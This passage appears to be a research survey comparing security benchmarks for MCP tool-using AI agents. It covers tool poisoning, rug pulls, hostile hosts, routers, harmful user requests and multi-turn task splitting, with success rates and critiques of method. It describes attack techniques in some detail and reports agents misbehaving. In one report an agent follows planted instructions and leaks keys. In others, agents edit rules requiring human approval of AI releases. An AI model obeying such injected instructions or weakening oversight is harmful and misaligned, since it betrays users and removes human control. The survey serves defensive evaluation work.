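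Zong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but several of their results fit it. All three attacks on the choice of tool succeed about half the time or more, while attacks that involve an odd command, file change or web address succeed 20% of the time or less. Parameter poisoning fits less well, because a call with the wrong ticker also looks ordinary, yet the attack succeeds only 19.2% of the time. Models may resist it because the user's request contains the correct value, which makes the conflict visible, although MCPTox's changed email recipients also conflict with the user's request, and its attacks on arguments were the most successful. A better test would keep the task and the harm the same and change only whether the harmful action goes through a familiar tool. There were also only 11 redirection cases, so the particular tasks could explain part of redirection's high success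 rate.

In function overlapping, a malicious tool has nearly the same name as a trusted one. In preference manipulation, the malicious tool has a flattering description, such as one calling it the most reliable of its kind. Zong and colleagues added a safety warning to users' requests, which raised the success rates of the two attacks by 9.36 and 7.34 percentage points respectively. The warning told models to watch for destructive commands, access to credentials and suspicious patterns of calls. A claim of reliability matches none of these, and might even lead a cautious model to choose the tool.

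*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on agents that actually run the tools. It uses 304 genuine tools from 25 servers and 405 malicious tools made by altering copies of them. Combining these with 65 user tasks and six harmful aims, such as changing a phone number in a file or ending a running process, gives about 2,000 cases. The cases cover 12 attack types, five single and seven combined. The average ASR across ten models was 40.35%, ranging from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

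In MSB, one attack succeeded less often when the agent also had the genuine tool. In this attack, a malicious tool returns a false error message with an instruction to do something harmful before the agent can get its result. The attack succeeded 39.21% of the time without the genuine tool. With the genuine tool available, the rate was 30.38% if the malicious copy had a line of praise in its description, and 14.62% if it had only a similar name. The similar names all ended in "_v1", which may have looked like an outdated version, so the attack could have succeeded more often with another suffix.

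### Results that contain instructions

In MCP-SafetyBench, instructions placed in tool results succeeded in 4 to 8 of 14 cases, depending on the model. MSB tests several forms of this attack. Tool results disguised as a new user message succeeded 45.69% of the time, somewhat more often than false error messages. Text planted in a file that a legitimate tool retrieves succeeded 20% of the time.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. GPT-4o-mini followed only 2.62% of the harmful instructions in tool descriptions but 91.80% of those in fake user messages in tool results. For GPT-5, the rates were 48.85% and 0.33%. The harmful aims were the same in both attacks, so the difference probably comes from where the instructions appeared and how the attacker presented them. MSB places tool descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often train models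 to rank above tool results. GPT-5 may have learned this ranking well, which would explain why it rarely followed instructions in results but often followed those in descriptions. A benchmark that tested only descriptions would rank GPT-4o-mini as much safer than GPT-5, and testing only results would reverse the ranking.

A server can also obtain information through the call itself, by listing a parameter that the tool doesn't need. This was MSB's most successful attack, with an average success rate of 76.50% and rates above 90% for five of the ten models. The result shows that agents tend to fill in whatever parameters a tool lists. But the extra parameter was the name of the language model, which is rarely a secret, so the result is weak evidence that agents would enter a password as readily.

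Combining a poisoned description with a fake user message raised the attack success rate to 56.07%, higher than for either attack alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that attacks at different stages reinforce each other. But combinations succeeded less often than the single attacks when the agent first had to pick the malicious tool over a genuine one, because this adds a step at which the attack can fail.

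MSB's overall average also depends on which attacks it includes, since all 12 types count equally regardless of how many cases each has. The rates for the poisoned-file attack are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases, while the attack that puts instructions in tool descriptions has around 300. A different selection of attacks could easily move the average by several points.

### Tools that change after approval

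In a rug pull, a developer offers a useful tool, then makes it malicious once users trust it. A security review at installation can't catch the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

MCP-SafetyBench has only seven rug-pull cases. Each of the 13 models failed in two, three or four of them, so the results don't show which models resist this attack better. The results do suggest that models don't check a call more closely after several normal ones.

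We have better evidence on how often tool servers change in practice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had made silent changes, such as rewriting their description while keeping the same identifiers. In a change closer to a rug pull, 370 of these servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these changes are probably innocent, because honest developers also edit descriptions and switch hosting companies, but they would make a malicious change harder to spot. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular tool now does something different.

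Rechecking a tool's behaviour after approval can help. The system in *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool fixed test requests when a user first approves it, then compares later answers with the original ones. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, this reduced corrupted calls from 93 to 20, or from 6.3% to 1.7% of the calls examined. The check works best for tools with stable answers, because a tool that returns today's share price should give a different answer tomorrow. An attacker could also learn to answer the test requests honestly.

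### Selected tools, executed calls and effects

The benchmarks in this section don't all count the same thing as a successful attack.

| Benchmark | What has to happen for an attack to count |
|---|---|
| MCPTox | The model outputs a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the attacker's action |
| MCP-SafetyBench | A checker finds signs of the attack in the log of the run |
| MSB, most attacks | A file has changed or a process has ended |
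| MSB, unneeded parameter | The log contains a call with the extra information |
| *When the Manual Lies* | A script finds the malicious effect in the container |
| MCP Pitfall Lab | The log links the attacker's input to a harmful action |

MCPTox therefore measures which tool the model selects and with what arguments, regardless of what would happen next. If a poisoned description leads the model to call the fake tool itself, Wang and colleagues count the attack as a failure, because they want to measure attacks that use only trusted tools. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed. If the same share holds for all models, about 12% of all tests would involve a misled model but be counted as safe in the ASR.

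In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) with 45 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests, but this rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had sent the attacker's tool call; in 23.0%, that it had contacted the attacker's server; and in 12.1%, that the server had received a planted secret. Confirmed theft of a secret therefore occurred in less than 3% of all tests. The 22.9% figure isn't necessarily an exaggeration, since an unauthorised call can be harmful in itself, but readers could easily mistake it for a rate of data theft.

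Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

The frameworks made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of them, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of any of the twelve. Pydantic AI did better than most, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names. Agent programs differed much more in *HarnessRisk*, perhaps because they come with their own tools and permissions. A scanner that looked for suspicious wording in tool descriptions would have blocked 20 of the 45 scenarios, but it would also have rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

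### Hardening the server while the model stays the same

Most of these benchmarks compare models and keep the servers fixed. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) also varied the servers. They built three small servers, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, with mistakes that developers commonly make. For example, the tool descriptions contained rules about where to send things, and the servers accepted any recipient. They then made a hardened version of each server by removing the rules from the descriptions, limiting sensitive actions to approved destinations, and adding checks and detailed logs. This took an average of 27 lines of code per server.

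A larger test, run before the versions were compared, used four OpenAI models, and 31.9% of attacks succeeded over 2,579 completed runs. Instructions in images succeeded most often, at 38.7%, followed by malicious servers at 34.5% and poisoned descriptions at 22.6%. Prompts that combined several attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for prompts with a single attack.

With the same model before and after, hardening had mixed effects:

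| Server | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The email result shows that a server can stop an attack without a better model. If the server accepts only approved recipients, a deceived agent can still try to email an attacker, but the message won't be sent. MCPTox would count the attempted call as a successful attack, while a benchmark that checks the call's effects would count it as a failed one.

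In a separate test, Hao and Tan put an attacker's destination in an image. With the original server, the agent sent its message there in all five runs. With the hardened server, the agent still read the image and sent a message each time, but never to the attacker's destination, so the improvement didn't come from blocking the user's task. The server's checks may not account for all of the improvement, because the hardened descriptions also changed the text the model read.

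This kind of hardening depends on an honest developer. It protects the email server's own tools from misuse, but it doesn't stop a hostile server from adding a misleading description to the same context.

The higher rate for documents may be due to chance. If each figure comes from 36 runs, as the published run count suggests, successes rose from three to nine. The result still shows why checking the code isn't enough. Across the three servers, the code analyser found 29 problems before hardening and none afterwards. A second checker, which also looked at descriptions and parameters, still found 16 problems, down from 27. Hao and Tan's risk score for the document server fell by about two thirds, from 15.75 to 5.40, even though attacks on it succeeded more often. They treat such checks as evidence that a developer has fixed known mistakes, and use test runs to measure whether attacks still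 work.

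## Attacks placed in the host or the user's request

Hardening a server doesn't help if the host, the software that runs the agent, changes a call before sending it, or if the user asks for something harmful. MCP-SafetyBench, by Zong and colleagues, has 30 cases in which the host alters messages and 32 that its designers class as user attacks. It reports average success rates of 81.94% for host attacks, 39.39% for user attacks and 33.53% for server attacks. Host attacks succeed most often, but some of them may give the model nothing to notice and so mainly test the host.

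### What a hostile host can change

The four types of host attack come from *MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a safer version of MCP and calls them client-side attacks. The case counts and averages in the table are derived from the success rates that Zong and colleagues published for each model.

| Type | What the attacker changes | What might reveal it to the model | Cases | Average ASR |
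|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent injection | The user's request, or the plan based on it | The original request, if it is still in the context | 12 | 85.9% |
| Data tampering | A tool's output or another message in transit | A second source, or figures that don't add up | 8 | 61.5% |
| Replay injection | Nothing, but a valid earlier request arrives again | A record of the first request | 9 | 80.3% |
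| Identity spoofing | Metadata about who is making the request | Possibly nothing | 1 | 100% |

In an intent injection, a request for share prices might become a call to a file-editing tool. If the host makes the change before the model receives the request, no model can both resist the attack and serve honest users. Suppose Anna asks for Johnson & Johnson's share price and a hostile host changes the company to Tesla, while Ben really does want Tesla's price. With *c*(*s*) again standing for the context that the host builds and π for the model, identical contexts mean that

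π(*a* | *c*(*s*_Anna)) = π(*a* | *c*(*s*_Ben))

for every output *a*. The model therefore looks up Tesla for Anna exactly as often as it does for Ben. A lower ASR would mean failing Ben more often. The model can still help by naming the company in its answer, because Anna might then spot the mistake, but an automated test has no Anna to read it.

Zong and colleagues describe intent injection as a change "during planning", so the original request may still have been in the context in some cases. Seven of the 12 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, and all 12 succeeded against o4-mini, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o's apparent resistance could partly reflect a lack of ability, since it completed only 16.8% of tasks even without an attack. But Kimi K2 was hardly better at ordinary tasks, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

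Data tampering results varied much less between models. Ten of the 13 models failed five of the eight cases, two failed four and one failed six. Command injection through a server succeeded in 1 to 26 of 31 cases, depending on the model. The smaller variation suggests that the outcome of data tampering depends mainly on the case rather than the model. If a host inflates a company's revenue and the agent has no second source, even a careful model will probably repeat the false figure.

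A replay attack might repeat a money transfer that the user has already approved. A model could detect the repetition if the first transfer is in its context, but not if the host resends the old tool call without involving the model. The bank's server is better placed to stop this, for example by giving each transfer a unique identifier and rejecting duplicates.

In identity spoofing, forged metadata makes an ordinary request look as if it came from an administrator, and the host then runs commands it would otherwise block. Access-control software normally checks identities. The model can at least read the fake user messages that Zhang and colleagues put in tool results, and see where they appear.

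Identity spoofing succeeded against all 13 models, but with only one case, this doesn't show how often other spoofing attempts would work.

Jing and colleagues had tested these attack types differently. In their benchmark, MCIP-bench, a model reads the record of a finished dialogue instead of carrying out a task, then judges whether the interaction was safe or assigns it to one of eleven categories. The record can contain both the user's request and a tool call that departs from it, which is more evidence than a model behind a hostile host might get. Even so, the best existing model, DeepSeek-R1, judged safety correctly only 67.4% of the time and chose the right category 42.3% of the time. These scores measure how well a model would work as a monitor, so they don't predict how often it would fall for an attack while carrying out a task.

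### Tampering between the agent and the model

Messages can also change outside the host. Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that provides access to several companies' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router decrypts the agent's traffic and opens a separate encrypted connection to the model's provider. The router can therefore read every prompt and tool call, and the agent can't tell whether the router has changed a response.

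*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in real use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets. A better model can't prevent a router from altering a call after the model has produced it.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign their models' responses so that the agent program can detect changes. The signature would also have to cover the user's request, because signing the response alone wouldn't show whether the router had changed the request on its way to the model.

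### Hostile users, deceived users and poisoned sources

The five types of user attack involve different people, and in one of them nobody has to be hostile.

| Type | Example | Who might be responsible | Cases | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | Adding a command to a startup file that opens a backdoor | A hostile user, or someone who tricked the user | 10 | 26.2% |
| Remote access control | Adding a stranger's login key to the computer | A hostile user, or someone who tricked the user | 10 | 13.1% |
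| Credential theft | Reading passwords or access keys from a configuration file | A hostile user, or someone who tricked the user | 9 | 41.9% |
| Retrieval-agent deception | Planting instructions in public documents | An outsider | 2 | 46.2% |
| Excessive privileges misuse | Using a file editor only to read a file | Possibly nobody | 1 | 61.5% |

The first four types come from *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025), which demonstrated them on Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B. For the first three, Radosevich and Halloran typed the harmful request directly. They note that a real attacker would need access to the victim's computer, so the threat is fairly low in general but more serious in a shared office.

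Whether the model refused often depended on how the request was worded. When the command to add a backdoor to a startup file was encoded, Claude decoded it, recognised it as dangerous and refused. When the command was in plain text, Claude mentioned the risk but added the backdoor anyway. Llama refused only requests that contained openly harmful words such as "steal" or "backdoor", and carried out the same requests when they didn't contain those words. A benchmark with one fixed wording per case could therefore overstate or understate a model's resistance.

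The text of a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. Adding a login key is routine if the key belongs to a colleague but dangerous if it belongs to a stranger. A user may also have copied the request from a fake installation guide without understanding it, in which case asking for confirmation or explaining the danger could be more useful than simply refusing. A test that records only whether the attack succeeded doesn't distinguish between these three responses.

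Retrieval-agent deception tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in the data it retrieves. In Radosevich and Halloran's demonstration, an attacker put instructions in a file about MCP, and the victim added the file to a searchable database. The victim then asked Claude to look up MCP in the database and act on the results. Claude followed the planted instructions, found two access keys on the computer and posted them to a company-wide Slack channel. Because the victim had asked Claude to act on the results, the demonstration doesn't show that Claude would have followed the instructions after a simple request for information.

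MCP-SafetyBench has only two cases of retrieval-agent deception. Five models failed both, two failed one and six failed neither, but two cases are too few to rank the models. Excessive privileges misuse has a single case, which tests whether an agent chooses the least powerful tool that will do the job. Eight models failed it. The benchmark classes this misuse as a user attack, but Jing and colleagues attribute a similar risk to a malicious server.

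Success rates varied much more between models for user attacks than for host attacks. Of the 32 user attacks, 4 succeeded against GPT-5, the fewest for any model, and 18 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 30 host attacks, between 18 (GPT-4o) and 27 (Kimi K2) succeeded. GPT-5 succumbed to 26 of them, so its resistance to harmful user requests gave it little protection when the host altered its messages.

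### How the averages change when every case counts equally

The published averages give every attack type the same weight, however few cases it has. For host attacks, the calculation is

(85.90 + 61.54 + 80.34 + 100) / 4 = 81.94%.

The single identity-spoofing case therefore counts as much as all 12 cases of intent injection.

The number of cases of each type can be worked out from the models' individual rates. For data tampering, these are 50%, 62.5% and 75%, or 4, 5 and 6 out of 8. Multiplying each model's rate by the number of cases gives its number of successful attacks. Across all 13 models, the host attacks succeeded as follows:

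- intent injection: 134 of 156
- data tampering: 64 of 104
- replay injection: 94 of 117
- identity spoofing: 13 of 13

That makes 305 successes out of 390, or 78.2%. The same method gives these totals for user attacks:

- malicious code execution: 34 of 130
- remote access control: 17 of 130
- credential theft: 49 of 117
- retrieval-agent deception: 12 of 26
- excessive privileges misuse: 8 of 13

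One of the three attack groups succeeded 120 times out of 416 (28.8%), and server attacks succeeded 845 times out of 2,379 (35.5%). Across all three groups, 1,270 of 3,185 attacks succeeded, which matches the paper's overall average of about 39.9%.

If every case is weighted equally, server attacks succeed more often than user attacks, which reverses the published order. The order also depends on how preference manipulation is classified. It is a server attack, but the published averages seem to count it as a user attack.

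| Position | Published average | Types equal, preference manipulation as server attack | Cases equal, preference manipulation as server attack | Cases equal, preference manipulation as user attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 81.9% | 81.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| User | 39.4% | 37.8% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Server | 33.5% | 34.8% | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Host attacks have the highest rate in all four columns. User attacks have a higher rate than server attacks in three columns and a lower rate in the fourth. Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between user and server attacks (p = 0.587), so they don't claim that user attacks are more effective.

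Averaging over types, rather than weighting cases equally, makes sense if each type matters equally and has enough cases for a reliable rate. Here, one case of excessive privileges misuse accounts for 12.3 of the 37.8 percentage points in the user average. Without that type and retrieval-agent deception, the average of the remaining three types is 27.0%, close to the rate when cases are weighted equally.

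### A safety warning helps against openly harmful requests

Zong and colleagues tested a safety warning that instructed models to refuse malicious requests and watch for suspicious tool calls. With the warning, the overall attack success rate (ASR) fell from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

The small overall change conceals large changes in both directions. The table converts the published changes into numbers of successful attacks.

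| Attack type | Without the warning | With the warning | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | 34 of 130 | 6 of 130 | −21.5 |
| Credential theft | 49 of 117 | 24 of 117 | −21.4 |
| Remote access control | 17 of 130 | 3 of 130 | −10.8 |
| Function overlapping | 150 of 299 | 178 of 299 | +9.4 |
| Preference manipulation | 136 of 286 | 157 of 286 | +7.3 |
| All 20 types | 1,270 of 3,185 | 1,231 of 3,185 | −1.2 |

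The warning cut successful attacks by two thirds, from 100 to 33, for the three types in which the user asks for something openly harmful. These types make up only 29 of the benchmark's 245 cases, so the warning's large effect against hostile users barely changes the overall average.

The effect also varied between models. The attack success rate fell for seven of the nine proprietary models, including o4-mini (down 9.0 points, or 22 cases), and rose for all four open-source models, including Kimi K2 (up 5.3 points, or 13 cases). Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their outputs vary.

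The warning's instruction to choose caution whenever in doubt could also lead the model to refuse legitimate work with passwords or system files. The control with alarming tool descriptions doesn't show whether this happens, because it used harmless repository tools and omitted the warning.

### MCPSecBench tests complete products

A written warning only changes what the model reads. A host could also check the model's tool calls, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that hosts carry out operations prompted by a tool's description without independently verifying them. To measure how well a host protects its users, researchers have to test the host as people use it.

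Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, did this with three products: Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform running GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor with its default settings. They began by writing down rules that a secure MCP system should follow, and treated any violation as an attack. For messages between clients and servers, the rule is

Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*),

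meaning that any message *m* that arrives must have come unaltered from an authorised sender. On the host, every operation with side effects needs authorisation, and the configuration has to be secure. Other rules cover the handling of user prompts and the behaviour of tools.

The benchmark has 17 attacks in four groups. Yang and colleagues ran each one 15 times per product, using software that operates the products' graphical interfaces. These are the average success rates without additional defences:

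| Target | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Yang and colleagues group attacks differently from MCP-SafetyBench. Their client attacks include harmful user prompts, which would count as user attacks in MCP-SafetyBench, and their host attacks exploit bugs and insecure settings. Their closest match to MCP-SafetyBench's data tampering is a protocol attack in which someone intercepts traffic between client and server. This attack counts as a success if the attacker can read or change the messages, whether or not the model is deceived.

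Nine of the 17 attacks succeeded every time on all three products. Four of them were server attacks, such as tool poisoning. The other five were software faults that don't depend on the model's judgement:

- A faulty configuration update makes the host stop working.
- A malicious website gains access to a server on the user's own computer.
- An attacker intercepts unencrypted traffic.
- A malicious server exploits a known bug in an old version of a client component.
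- An insecure setting opens a local server to everyone on the same network.

Each of these attacks requires particular conditions, such as the outdated component, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that every installation is exposed. Fifteen runs of a software fault show that it is reproducible, which is a different kind of evidence from 15 outputs of a model. How often the fault occurs in practice depends on how many people have the vulnerable setup.

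Excluding these faults lowers Claude Desktop's average client rate from 33.3% to 0% and its average host rate from 58.3% to 16.7%. OpenAI's averages fall to 50% in both groups. The original averages matter to someone deciding whether to install a product, but they understate how well Claude resisted the attacks that its judgement could affect.

Some attacks labelled as host attacks depend on the model. In the "sandbox escape" test, the researchers connected each product to a server with a known flaw and tried to run system commands through it. Claude Desktop refused every time, while the other two products ran the commands every time. In other cases, the attack fails because of the software. A tool-shadowing attack succeeded only 6.7% of the time in Cursor, and the results table counts the other 93.3% as refusals. Yang and colleagues traced the low rate to a limit on using several tools in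 sequence within one turn, which the attack required. Cursor hadn't detected the attack, so a later version without that limit might be vulnerable.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the host, because each product ran a different model or chose one automatically. Running the same model in all three products, as *HarnessRisk* did across its agent programs, would have helped. The data-theft result also depends on the test prompt. The attack stole a list of the agent's tools, and its 100% success rate came from a prompt that explicitly asked for the full list. Without that prompt, the products sometimes revealed only one tool's name or none.

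Yang and colleagues also tried two defences that monitor the agent while it works, Jing and colleagues' guard model and a system called Firewalled-Agentic-Networks. Across 11 attack types, the guard model blocked an average of 17.9% of attacks and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks blocked 28.9%. The second average counts two attack types that Firewalled-Agentic-Networks doesn't cover as zero, and without them it would be about 35.3%. The guard model also raised the cost of testing Cursor from $0.11 to $0.46 per round. Neither defence applied to the five software faults, which need encryption, authentication, safer settings or an update.

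## Harm spread over several user turns

A user can get an agent to do something harmful without sending any message that looks harmful by itself. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since a compressed copy exists. Finally, the user asks it to clear out all compressed files, which deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

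The agent's action *a*ₖ in turn *k* changes the state of the files from *s*ₖ₋₁ to *s*ₖ. Deleting compressed files is harmless in most states *s*ₖ₋₁ but disastrous if those files include the last copy of the data. A filter that reads only the latest message has no access to *s*ₖ₋₁, and an agent can overlook that state even when the whole conversation is in its context.

In this section, "turn" means a user turn, not an agent step. The attacker is usually the user or someone with access to the user's account. Benchmark designers build harmful sequences by splitting a harmful task across turns, placing a risky request after ordinary work, or letting an automated user adapt to the agent's replies.

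### Splitting a harmful task

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks, each in two versions. The single-turn version states the whole task in one message, while the multi-turn version spreads it over two to seven messages, averaging 3.19. The tasks involve a web browser (140 tasks), a command line, a file system and a PostgreSQL database (70 each), and the note-taking service Notion (15).

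Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the multi-turn versions, choosing from eight methods. About 70% of the sequences keep the harmful task whole but hide it behind an extra layer, such as a harmless name that the agent later looks up. The others divide the task into parts, which the agent either combines or carries out one after another until their effects add up to the harm. The researchers reviewed every sequence and had the model rewrite those that had lost the original goal.

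The evaluation covers six models running in the agent program OpenHands. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task, and a refusal in any turn counts as a refusal of the whole task.

| Model | ASR, single-turn | ASR, multi-turn | Change in points | Refusals, single-turn | Refusals, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 71.8% | +27.1 | 43.6% | 15.3% |
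| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1% | 78.1% | +23.0 | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 39.7% | +14.2 | 66.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5% | 78.9% | +13.4 | 22.7% | 6.0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 63.3% | 73.2% | +9.9 | 21.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2% | 84.9% | +8.8 | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| Average | 55.0% | 71.1% | +16.1 | 32.6% | 15.0% |

The average increase of 16% in the paper's abstract is in percentage points; the relative increase in ASR is 29%. Refusals fell by about as much as successes rose, while the share of runs that failed for other reasons hardly changed (from 12.4% to 13.9%). The ASR therefore seems to have risen because the agents refused less often, not because the split tasks were technically easier.

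The two versions in MT-AgentRisk have the same goal but different wording, and the benchmark doesn't compare the same request with and without earlier turns. The increase could therefore come from the disguise, from spreading the request over several messages, or from both.

The gain from splitting a task also depends on who writes the sequences and on the kind of tool. In a separate test, four security experts each split 25 harmful tasks, trying to get as many as possible past the agent. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39% to 93%, twice the gain on the main benchmark. Averaged over the six models, splitting the task added 29 percentage points for command-line tasks but only 8 for browser tasks.

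LlamaFirewall, which checks both prompts and actions, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 of the multi-turn tasks by only two or three percentage points. ToolShield, the researchers' own defence, has the agent try out a new tool in an isolated environment before deployment. The agent writes down what went wrong, and these lessons become part of its context. ToolShield lowered the average multi-turn ASR from 71.1% to 41.3%. With the lessons in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks.

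STAC, the source of the compressed-file example, has a stricter rule that every step except the last must look harmless. Its 483 cases are chains of two to six tool calls. One AI model plans each chain, and another runs it in the test environment and repairs any calls that fail. A third writes user messages that would plausibly lead to each call.

The tested agent starts from a prepared history in which it appears to have already carried out the early steps. An automated attacker then has up to three turns to get it to complete the final step. Across eight agents, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 80.0% after the first of these turns, 88.9% after the second and 91.2% after the third. The prepared history shortens the test and gives all agents the same starting point, but it also gives them no chance to refuse the early steps. The results therefore apply most directly to attackers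 who can forge a conversation history, for example in agent programs that accept old message logs.

STAC comes closer than MT-AgentRisk to comparing attacks with and without earlier turns. In 390 cases, the ASR was 95.1% with the prepared history and 72.8% when the attacker requested the final goal in a single message. But the single-message version allowed only one attempt, while the full version allowed up to three. Further attempts raised the average ASR across the eight agents by 11 points, so they may explain a good part of the 22-point gap. Nearly three quarters of the attacks worked without any history, so most of STAC's success doesn't depend on a long lead-up.

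Li, He and colleagues also applied MT-AgentRisk's splitting method in the same environments. It succeeded in 53.2% of cases, and the judge rated 27.4% of its prompts as harmful, compared with none of STAC's. Evidently, splitting a task doesn't guarantee that each part looks harmless. The judge was GPT-4.1, which also planned the attacks and was one of the tested agents. The researchers leave comparing its ratings with human ratings to future work.

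The attacker in these tests knew which files and data the environment contained. On real MCP servers, where it saw only the tool descriptions, its success rate against GPT-4.1 was much lower, at 35.5% with prepared chains and 12.5% when it improvised. That comparison used only 32 tasks.

### A risky request after ordinary work

In *Boiling the Frog*, the harmful request follows harmless office work and isn't split up. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 157 conversations, which they call chains. Of these, 135 contain at least one risky request and 22 are harmless controls.

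Each chain has its own folder of policies, access lists, training records or similar files. The agent can list, read and write files, and its changes persist from one turn to the next. The agent's instructions describe it as an office assistant and don't mention a safety test.

In one chain, the folder contains the rules for releasing new AI models. The user asks what the files contain, has the agent explain the approval process, and then requests a legitimate change to a testing threshold. Next, the user mentions a tight deadline and asks what is holding up the release. In the fifth turn, the user makes the risky request, which concerns the rule that a person must approve each release. An attack counts as successful only if the file ends up in the unsafe state the designers specified in advance, regardless of what the agent tells the user.

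Across nine models, 623 of 1,403 risky requests succeeded, an attack success rate (ASR) of 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. These rates are conservative because unclear outcomes count as failed attacks. About a fifth of all outcomes were unclear. For Devstral 2512, 66 of 156 were unclear, so its ASR of 50.6% could be a considerable underestimate.

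Models refused only 5 of 1,020 requests in the harmless controls, so they were not rejecting all work on sensitive-looking files. An agent that didn't refuse may still have done the work incorrectly.

Requests that weakened human control over AI systems, like the one in the release example, succeeded 93.3% of the time. The rates for individual models imply ten such requests per model, so this is 84 successes in 90 attempts. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out eight of the ten. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that these edits look like routine administration and that safety training rarely covers them. If they are right, the wording and subject of a request may matter more than its place in the conversation.

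The benchmark can't settle this, because it doesn't run the same risky request without the earlier turns. Attacks succeeded less often in chains that open with a risky request than in turns 3 to 10, but those are different chains with different requests. If the designers placed more of the routine-looking requests late, the later turns would have a higher ASR even if the preceding work had no effect on the agent.

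Failure patterns also differ between models. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 72% of "slow-boil" cases, where pressure builds gradually, compared with 23.1% overall. Devstral failed in every case where the risky request came early or was introduced rapidly. Each model ran each chain only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Users that adapt to the agent

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, an automated hostile user that changes its approach when the agent resists. One AI model invents a harmless-seeming persona and divides the harmful goal into phases. A second model, the attacker, plays the persona and talks to the tested agent. After each reply, a third model checks for a refusal and a fourth checks whether the current phase is complete. The attacker uses comments from both checks to help choose its next message.

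STING takes its goals from 44 harmful behaviours in AgentHarm, the earlier benchmark of openly harmful requests. Each behaviour is worded four ways, which gives 176 prompts. For each prompt, STING tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and stops as soon as one strategy completes all its phases.

An ordinary success rate doesn't show how much effort an attack took. Talokar and colleagues therefore borrow methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to occur. Let *S* be the number of the first strategy that succeeds, or infinity if none does. The discovery function

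*D*(*s*) = Pr(*S* ≤ *s*)

is the probability that the attacker has succeeded by strategy *s*. Adding *D*(1) to *D*(10) gives a single score, which they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of prompts within ten strategies. If all the failures occur with the first strategy, the score is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If they all occur with the tenth, it is 0.6. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the second agent is much harder to attack.

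The corresponding hazard,

*h*(*s*) = Pr(*S* = *s* | *S* ≥ *s*),

is the chance that strategy *s* succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. The researchers used it to compare attacks in different languages and found no consistent pattern. The hazard for Gemini 3 Flash was higher in Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next had a lower hazard in Telugu, apparently because it made more mistakes when using tools in that language.

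This analysis measures "time" by the number of strategies, not user turns. A rising discovery curve therefore shows that a persistent attacker eventually finds a strategy that works, but not that an agent becomes less careful as a conversation gets longer.

The main results use AgentHarm's score, which gives partial credit for completing parts of a harmful task. The last two columns give the best score from up to five or ten strategies.

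| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
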